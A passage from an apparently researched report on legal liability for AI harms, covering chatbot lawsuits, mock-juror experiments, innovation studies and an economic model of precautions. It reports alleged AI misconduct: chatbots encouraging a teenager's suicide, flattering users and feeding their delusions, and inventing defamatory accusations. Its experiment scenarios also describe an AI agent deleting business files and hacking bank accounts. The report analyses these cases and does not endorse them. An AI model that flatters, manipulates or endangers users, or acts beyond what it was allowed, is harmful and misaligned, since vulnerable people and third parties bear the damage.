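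Jurors might well assign users less blame than they assigned McGee, because he only had to look up to see the junction, whereas a parent may be unable to recognise a wrong dose. Driver-assistance cases are therefore a poor guide to cases where the user cannot realistically supervise the system. A software agent that works for hours with nobody watching is closer to a robotaxi, and because of settlements, courts have largely not decided which test of defect applies to robotaxis.

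## What courts have decided about chatbots and other general-purpose AI

A design-defect claim requires a product. Tesla's cars were clearly products, but a chatbot's developer can argue that the chatbot is a service. If a court agrees, strict products liability does not apply, and an injured person has to prove negligence. Most chatbot rulings so far address this or other pretrial questions, so they settle little about which standard of defect should apply.

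### Product or service

The Second Restatement's examples of products are tangible things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts have generally refused to extend its rules to words and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

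A wrong dose from a chatbot is hard to classify because it resembles both the book and the instrument. The European directive's distinction between information and software raises the same difficulty.

The leading decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right now. It encouraged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

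Judge Anne Conway had to accept these allegations as true because the defendants moved to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. She held that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia's complaints about the design were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. She also objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide.

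Claims about design may be hard to separate from claims about content. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Someone who received a wrong dose could likewise argue that the answer reached her only because the developer had left out the checker, which would make hers a claim about design. The 4 people hurt despite the checker have no missing feature to cite, so their complaint would be about the answer itself, which in Judge Conway's view is not a product.

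Judge Conway also let the negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim too, since Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. Judge Conway did not decide whether the design was defective, which test of defect applied, or whether the app caused the death. No jury will decide these questions, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

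Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says the decision confirms that courts are extending their focus on design features from social media to AI systems. That is plausible, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

State courts disagree about whether apps and social-media platforms are products. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver who hit them. In 2023 a California trial court found Facebook more like a service, though it did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products. Another California judge, who oversees a large group of social-media cases in Los Angeles, rejected product claims that year but let negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 a jury in one of those cases found Meta and YouTube negligent. California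 is especially important for chatbots because OpenAI is based there and faces many of its lawsuits in the state's courts. If judges there treat chatbots like social media, plaintiffs may have to rely mainly on negligence claims to win damages.

### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants in *Garcia* mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. If another court does treat output as protected speech, claims about what a chatbot wrote will be more likely to fail than, for example, a claim about a missing age check.

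Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, is less of an obstacle because it protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law does not protect AI-generated content. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

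### Walters v. OpenAI

The most direct test of whether a known error rate is negligent in itself is a case about a false statement, not an injury. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the case in detail from the company's side.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. It accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. In a new conversation he pasted only a web link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet. When he entered the link again, it described an invented lawsuit that accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. He tried once more, and it identified the accused man as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never held that position.

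Riehl was a friend of Walters, sat on the foundation's board and had the actual complaint. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. The next day both men entered the same words and did not get the same error. OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this, but it is poor evidence that the error was rare. If each man tried once, two attempts without the error are compatible with an error rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

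Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which is harm to a person's reputation through a false statement. Under defamation's own fault rules, a private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault under either standard, and Walters could not show recoverable damages.

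The ruling on fault matters most here. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would make things up. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) compares the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and repeats it anyway. Judge Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Finding fault on that basis "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", according to the order, which is quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. A developer would then be liable for every false output of its language model, however much care it took.

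This is correct under negligence law. Under the Hand formula, a company that knows of a risk is negligent only if it also fails to take a precaution worth its cost.

Walters never identified a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, described how the company had trained its models with human feedback to reduce errors. He said that every major language model hallucinates, and that checking the accuracy of answers as the model produces them is not technically feasible. Walters called no expert to reply. He asserted in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI had devoted a section to the issue.

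An opposing expert could have argued that OpenAI had further precautions available. One model can check another's answers before the user sees them, as the checker does in the dosing example, though it will miss some mistakes. This error also had an obvious trigger, because ChatGPT could not open the link and so had no basis for summarizing the document. OpenAI could have prevented the error without checking any facts by making the system keep refusing, as it did at first. The case therefore shows that a known error rate does not prove negligence, but it does not show that OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution.

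The standard of care was also easier for OpenAI to meet than the one in an ordinary injury case. In Georgia, negligence in defamation depends on the skill and care that members of the defendant's profession normally use, and Walters offered no evidence of that norm. As Goldman points out, OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets its own industry standard. In an injury case, a jury could find a whole industry careless for leaving out a cheap safeguard, as Judge Hand's court did with the tugboats.

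### How much the warnings counted

Riehl received warnings about ChatGPT when he signed up, in its terms of use, and below the box where he typed. The warning below the box mentioned inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. Judge Cason relied on the warnings and this knowledge in finding that the output did not state facts about Walters.

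AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) praises the decision for encouraging developers to warn users and to reduce errors. The decision gives developers a stronger incentive to warn than to reduce errors, because a warning costs almost nothing, while the research that White described is expensive. Goldman notes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of lawsuit has no future.

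A warning that protects a developer from a defamation claim may not protect it from an injury claim. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe about someone, so if Riehl did not believe the story, Walters's reputation with him was not harmed. But an injury claim may come from someone who never saw the warning, like the child in the dosing example.

### The airline's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal had taken a much stricter view of warnings and checking in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the airline's website, where the policy was that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

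The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 for the difference in fares.

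The claim succeeded even though it was for purely financial loss, because the airline was dealing directly with its own customer. But *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and it concerned a deployer rather than a developer. The tribunal did not examine the chatbot's overall error rate, and the airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In both *Moffatt* and *Walters*, the losing side offered little evidence about precautions, which may explain the different results better than any difference in the law.

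### False statements that continue after a complaint

A developer's position is weaker once someone has reported an error. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024 that its chatbot, Bard, was spreading lies about him, and that he wrote to the company in July and August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several accused him of sexual assault, others claimed he had a criminal record, and four placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. Google does not contend that the statements were true.

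In July 2026, Delaware judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026). Google had relied on *Walters*, but she pointed out that Judge Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she could not yet tell which warnings users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike Georgia's, does not require anyone to have believed the statement. Starbuck, unlike Walters, says he notified the company before the statements at issue appeared.

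Delaware lets a case proceed if the claim could conceivably succeed, so the ruling does not establish that Google was at fault. The Hoover Institution describes the state's rules as unusually permissive. Some of the allegations are weak. Starbuck says Google's own AI admitted that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. A chatbot does not normally know how many people saw an answer or why its developer made a decision, so these admissions may well be hallucinations too. Judge Adams declined to disregard them before the parties had gathered evidence.

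If Starbuck can prove that the right people at Google knew of the falsehoods and did nothing, he may be able to show actual malice, which Walters could not. Notice would also matter in an ordinary negligence case, because the developer would then know which error to fix. Blocking one false sentence is easy, but the 22 statements included many different accusations, so Google might have had to stop its tools from discussing Starbuck at all. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood and later dropped the case.

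### Lawsuits over suicide, violence and medical advice

Claims over physical harm fit the tort rules in this debate more closely. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed the model he used, GPT-4o, to make users emotionally dependent and rushed its safety testing. They also allege that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet ChatGPT kept the conversations going. They claim negligence and strict liability for defective design and inadequate warnings.

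The Raines' proposed alternatives include ending conversations about methods of suicide, checking users' ages and giving parents controls. Unlike retraining a model, each is a separate feature that an expert can describe and test. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, so it would struggle to argue that such controls were impossible. As with the 23 "strikeouts" in *Benavides*, the 377 flagged messages were signs of danger that the company's own system had allegedly recorded.

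OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam broke its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether a company can expect a suicidal teenager to follow its terms. The directions to seek help are stronger evidence of care, though the Raines can argue that a safeguard is inadequate if ChatGPT's later responses in the same conversation undo its effect.

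Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions or mental breakdowns. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite warnings that it was too flattering. By June 2026 more than 20 suits were pending against the company, according to Stan.

Violence against other people raises a harder question of causation, because a criminal chose to commit it. One suit against OpenAI concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. OpenAI can argue that the gunman alone was responsible. The plaintiffs would have to show that his crime was a foreseeable result of how ChatGPT responded to him, and that a reasonable safeguard would probably have prevented it. If the chatbot worked just as the gunman expected, a consumer-expectations claim could fail for the same reason as the one over the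 Oklahoma City bomb.

The state of Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, the first state to do so. According to Stan, the state alleges that ChatGPT is an unsafe product and has played a part in mass shootings and users' suicides. The attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, and the potential penalties run into billions of dollars. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs whether or not it succeeds. A penalty could deter OpenAI even if individual victims cannot prove what caused their injuries, but it would not in itself compensate them.

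The claim most like the dosing example is a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs. For a risk-utility claim, he would need to show a safer alternative, such as firmly sending anyone with his symptoms to a doctor.

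### Rare errors and dispositions

In most of these injury claims, the plaintiffs blame a tendency that appears across many conversations, such as flattering users, agreeing with their delusions or keeping them talking, rather than a rare, random mistake. Developers can measure such a tendency far more easily than a rare error. If a model encourages a delusion in 2% of suitable test conversations, 500 tests will reveal about ten examples. The same number of tests has only a 0.5% chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers, such as giving a dangerous dose.

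OpenAI's experience shows that developers can detect and reduce such tendencies. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering, and then acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for this before release. In October 2025 it reported that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. A design-defect claim needs this kind of comparison, although the figures do not measure how often real users came to harm.

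A disposition is therefore easier to handle under the existing rules. A plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have run the test, and she can cite the better-behaved version as an alternative design if it was available in time, so she does not need strict liability to win. She can make neither argument about rare errors that remain after every worthwhile precaution, so the choice of standard matters much more for them.

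Long conversations blur this distinction. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and its failures are independent, a user who sends 300 risky messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one bad reply. The real risk may grow faster than this, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. An error that is rare per message can therefore be almost certain for the most vulnerable users, and a developer that measures only single replies will miss it.

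Courts have seen more cases about how a chatbot tends to behave than about rare errors, but they have mostly ruled before hearing the evidence. *Garcia* was about an app's design and settled. *Starbuck* is about falsehoods that allegedly continued after complaints, and the judge has decided only that the case can proceed. *Walters* comes closest to testing a rare error on a full record, but the plaintiff admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he suggested no precaution. None of these rulings decides who should pay when a carefully built system gives a rare answer that injures someone.

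The pastor's case could raise that question if his evidence shows only that certain answers were wrong. If it shows instead that ChatGPT regularly adapted its medical advice to suit his faith, his case will also be about a disposition.

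## Experiments and field studies on blame, safety and innovation

Courts have rarely judged an AI error on full evidence, so most of what is known about how people judge such errors comes from experiments. Researchers typically write a short story about an accident, change one fact, such as whether a person or a computer was driving, and compare the answers of people who read different versions. Separately, economists have studied what companies in other industries did when their liability rose or fell.

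### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments about a car that kills a pedestrian while a human and a computer share the driving. One drives, and the other is supposed to step in when necessary. In some versions, the first driver stays safely on course and the second wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made that mistake, human or computer. In other versions, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both are at fault. Participants then blamed the human more than the computer.

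That gap varied greatly. On a 100-point scale, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine in the first two experiments, which together had nearly 1,200 participants. The gap was 11 points when the researchers presented the story as a newspaper article, and less than 3 points when they showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. A 3-point gap would hardly affect a verdict, but the researchers still expected juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when a driver had also made a mistake. The *Benavides* jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) had predicted larger and more frequent punitive awards against makers of automated vehicles.

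*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) found the opposite pattern. Participants who read about crashes of partly automated cars blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. The experiments therefore don't reliably predict how a jury would divide blame between a dosing assistant and a parent who failed to check its answer.

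### When the machine acts alone

Results are more consistent when no human is supervising. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, the machine's average blame rating was 76 when the car was fully automated and 60 when a human was supposed to supervise it. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants blamed the manufacturers of fully automated cars a great deal and the users only a little.

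Judges react similarly. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada. One group of 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian as she glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either the human driver's vision or the self-driving car's sensors. The judges assigned the taxi 43% of the fault on average when a person was driving and 52% when the car drove itself.

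This difference would affect who recovers damages. In the states where these judges sat, a pedestrian who is mostly at fault receives nothing. Under that rule, 51% of the judges would have awarded her damages if a person had been driving, and 67% if the taxi had driven itself. A self-driving fleet would therefore need about 24% fewer accidents of this kind to lose only as many claims as a fleet with human drivers.

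The other 436 judges set damages for pain and suffering after a crash for which the taxi company had accepted full responsibility. They awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human was driving. That difference is less certain, because the median was $100,000 in both cases and more than a fifth of the judges gave no figure.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also gave the human driver different names in Minnesota and Texas. "Brad" received 39% of the fault and "Bonnie" 47%, and Bonnie's share did not differ significantly from the self-driving car's 52%. Some of the apparent prejudice against machines may therefore depend on which human the researchers chose for comparison. A reasonable-person benchmark has the same problem if jurors picture different people.

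People may even blame a machine for an accident that someone else caused. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, by De Freitas and colleagues, reports three experiments with about 2,700 people. Participants held the maker of a blameless self-driving car more liable than a blameless human driver, because they more readily imagined what the car could have done to avoid the crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study in which people blamed their self-driving car for a crash that another car had clearly caused.

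This habit could distort a design-defect case, because jurors can always imagine that a dosing assistant could have declined to answer. Unlike a test based on expectations, the risk-utility test at least requires them to consider what other users lose when the assistant refuses.

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) links blame to what people believe an automated vehicle can do. If the same is true of chatbots, the consumer-expectations test will become stricter as the public comes to believe AI is more capable. A developer could then halve its error rate and still lose a larger share of its cases, because the remaining errors would surprise users more.

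### How safe the public wants a machine to be

In surveys of acceptable risk, people judge a machine's overall record instead of a single accident. Liu and colleagues, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), asked about 500 residents of Tianjin, China, whether they would accept various rates of road death from either human-driven or self-driving cars. This survey is the source of the margins that Koopman and Widen cite, which are four to five times as safe as a human driver for a tolerable self-driving car and about a hundred times as safe for a broadly acceptable one.

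Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found similarly high safety demands in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), based on three studies with 4,566 people. They attribute the demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most drivers' belief that they are better than average. Someone who considers herself an excellent driver sees little benefit in a car that drives better than average. The researchers found these biases hard to overcome.

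At five times the safety of human advisers, the dosing assistant would be just about tolerable by the Tianjin standard and far from broadly acceptable. But that standard may not apply to dosing advice. Few parents think they know more about medicine doses than a pharmacist, so the belief in being better than average should matter less. The surveys also measured which risks people would accept, not who they think should pay for injuries. A person could accept the assistant's risks and still think its developer should compensate everyone it injures.

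### Telling jurors the error rate

A fleet-based test such as Geistfeld's would require jurors to take a system's overall record seriously. Rachlinski and Wistrich told all the judges in their experiment that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates, and the judges still treated the self-driving taxi more harshly. Because every judge received this information, the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the difference in treatment.

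In a more direct test, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a missed brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
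| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Telling jurors an AI's error rate can therefore change verdicts considerably. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to the doctor once they learn it is not. But the experiment did not test how jurors would treat the AI's developer, because the defendant was a doctor who used it. A developer that tells jurors the error rate also tells them it knew some patients would be hurt, and they may hold that against it.

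The same research group found that mock jurors also respond to visible precautions. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 people, published in March 2026, in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Only 53% did when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, although the extra reading made no difference to the patient.

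These figures suggest a more cautious version of the earlier calculation about Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which assumed that victims would win nine of ten cases without the checker and three of ten with it. If jurors instead found for 75% of victims without the checker and 53% with it, the developer would expect to pay $7.5 million a year without the checker and about $6.1 million with it, including the checker's cost. Installing the checker would still save the developer money, but the saving would fall from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Jurors might treat a software company differently from a doctor.

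A third set of experiments concerns a chemotherapy dose. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 American adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. In every version, an AI system recommends a dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

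Tacconelli and colleagues asked Americans to rate how reasonably a doctor acted in following or overruling an AI's advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they rated a doctor who followed it at 5.45 and one who overruled it at 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.16 and 5.03. German doctors, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in German courts, also preferred the doctor who followed standard advice. Participants therefore treated the AI's advice as some evidence of what a reasonable person would do, much as Abbott proposes for a later stage of automation. If a court excuses a doctor for following AI advice, the injured patient has more reason to sue the developer, but participants were not asked what they thought of the developer. They also read only one story and judged reasonableness rather than giving a verdict.

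### Harm caused by chatbots and agents

Two studies from 2026 are closer to general-purpose AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to divide fault for accidents among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The accidents included a harmful weight-loss plan and an AI agent's deletion of business files. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

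Much of the AI's share did not go to the company. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Another started with the same numbers but ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the loss was $100,000 and the victim's share reduced her damages, she would recover $15,000 less under the second participant's answer than under the first's.

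In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, people shifted some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user once the AI was off the list. The figure falls to 27% without those who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The study had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may come from people changing their minds for other reasons.

Courts could prevent this shift with a rule that assigns the AI's conduct to a company from the start, as Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" would. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making each careless deployer or user liable for everything the victim is entitled to recover. That would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors move the AI's blame to the victims themselves.

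In a final round, the researchers taught participants rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change who pays, and gave them a calculator that showed the amounts. Participants rarely moved a party across the legal threshold. This suggests jurors would not adjust the facts to defeat a rule they disliked, although these rules divided damages and did not define a defect.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in Britain and the United States about an AI agent that hacks bank accounts. When the user had asked it only to make money, 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. A later experiment, with about 160 people, added a developer. Participants considered the developer highly responsible and rated the user lower than when the story did not mention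 a developer.

Participants judged the developer about the same whether it had skipped its security tests or run them and ignored alarming results. The law can treat the second much more severely, because knowingly releasing a dangerous system may justify punitive damages. However, the two stories also differed in what the user did. In the story where the developer ignored its results, the user was a criminal who ordered the hacking, which may have drawn blame away from the developer. Neither story described a careful developer, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge the company behind the 4 injuries that remain after the checker.

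### When liability rose or fell in other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. When these costs were low or moderate, higher costs were associated with more research spending and more new products. When they were very high, higher costs were associated with less of both. At the average cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. This pattern is plausible because a company can often reduce its liability by redesigning a product, but may abandon the product if the cost becomes too high. The study does not compare negligence with strict liability, and research spending does not measure safety.

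Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) is a stronger test because it studies a sudden change in liability risk. Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon failed in many patients. The implant maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont largely won, but defending itself cost far more than the sales were worth, and large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting of such materials did not change significantly.

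This evidence again compares more liability with less, but DuPont may be the closest parallel to a general-purpose AI developer, because it sold a material with many uses and could give up one small, risky market at little cost. A developer whose model answers medical questions among millions of others could likewise block those questions for everyone, while a company that sells only a dosing assistant couldn't do so without giving up its business.

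The earlier *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found the opposite effect. When American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices, probably because health-care providers had less reason to buy equipment that prevents accidents. Holding deployers liable could similarly create demand for safer AI, even as holding developers liable reduces the supply. This study also compares two amounts of liability under broadly the same standard.

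Liability can drive manufacturers out of a market, as it did with a childhood vaccine in the United States. According to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine product-liability suits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays for listed injuries without proof of fault.

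The vaccine law comes closer to a comparison between standards, because victims no longer had to prove a defect. But it did not make manufacturers strictly liable. The tax is the same however safe a company's vaccine is, and the Supreme Court held that the law bars claims over vaccine design. Safety still improved in the 1990s, when manufacturers introduced a whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects. Regulators and government purchasing also heavily influence vaccines, and no regulator approves a chatbot's answers in the same way.

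Lawsuits can also improve safety by uncovering facts. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued General Motors, and their engineering expert discovered that the company had changed the car's ignition switch without changing its part number. GM began recalling cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The case shows the value of letting victims demand evidence, but not which standard works best, since strict liability might have led GM to settle before the expert examined the switch.

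### Whether AI developers respond to liability

None of these studies measures how an AI developer changes its testing, safeguards or prices when its liability changes. The experiments measure what other people think after an injury, and the field studies cover products that companies redesign over years, whereas an AI developer can change its system overnight. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, but the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit caused the change. The drop in investigation and disclosure that Ramakrishnan fears would be especially hard to detect, because an investigation that a company decides not to run leaves no public record.

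Countries are adopting the European directive at different times, so researchers could compare them to study some of these effects. Developers usually offer the same model throughout Europe, so countries may differ in which features are available rather than in the model itself. New safety regulation in the same period could also affect the results. Still, researchers could send the same thousand dosing questions to each major assistant every month, from several countries, and record how often each one refuses, how often it is wrong and what warnings it gives.

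## What economic models say about ordinary accidents

There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond to liability, so economists use models to predict their behaviour. They assume that a company does whatever costs it least and work out what that would be under each rule. The predictions depend heavily on the models' other assumptions, some of which fit a chatbot much better than others.

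### The basic model of care

A developer spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises the sum of the two costs:

x + p(x)L.

More care is worthwhile as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. The developer of the dosing assistant can install no checker, the first checker for $4 million, or both, with the second costing another $5 million.

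| Per year | No checker | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | none | $4 million | $9 million |
| Harm | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Developer pays under strict liability | $10 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| Developer pays under negligence | $10 million | $4 million | $9 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both care and harm, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Under negligence, a court that sets the standard correctly requires one checker. The developer pays for all ten injuries if it leaves the checker out, but only for the checker if it installs it. It therefore installs one checker under either rule. This holds even if a careless developer owes damages only for the six injuries the checker would have prevented, because those damages total $6 million and the checker costs $4 million.

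This result assumes that every victim sues. If half of them never connect their illness with the chatbot's answer, a strictly liable developer pays $5 million without the checker and $6 million with it, so it leaves the checker out. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to add the checker only if more than two-thirds of victims sue. The same is true of negligence if a careless developer pays only for the six extra injuries, but if it pays for all ten, more than 40% is enough. Courts could raise damages to make up for the missing claims, but they would have to know how many victims had not sued. The model also assumes that the developer can pay whatever it owes, which may be false in a catastrophe.

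### Precautions that a court cannot see

Suppose that $1 million a year of research into training methods would prevent 2 of the 4 injuries that remain after the developer installs the checker, but no plaintiff could find out that the research was possible. A strictly liable developer would do the research, because its yearly cost would fall from $8 million to $7 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for those injuries, so it would skip the research, which would raise its yearly cost from $4 million to $5 million. As a result, 2 more people would be hurt each year than under strict liability.

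Finding out about the research might not even help the victims, because each of the 4 could show only a 50% chance that the research would have saved her, just short of "more likely than not".

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell considers this a general advantage of strict liability. He doubts that courts could decide whether a self-driving car's sensors ought to detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. A strictly liable manufacturer has a financial reason to make such decisions well even if no judge ever learns of them.

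The argument depends on courts being poorly informed, and they mostly are about general-purpose AI. Developers keep their training methods secret, and an expert witness can rarely afford to train a comparable model. Courts know more when a lawsuit uncovers internal documents or a rival publishes the same research. But even strict liability may produce too little research if rivals can copy the findings. If a $3 million project would prevent each of two companies from causing $2 million of harm, it is worth doing, but neither company would pay for it alone.

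### Setting an acceptable failure rate

A court could judge how often the system fails instead of identifying the missing precaution. Buiten (2023), in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, argues that courts applying product liability to autonomous AI will have to set an acceptable failure rate. The rate they choose can make a defect test work like negligence, strict liability, or no liability. The table assumes that the developer pays for every injury if its assistant exceeds the limit, and for none otherwise. The research is available in every row.

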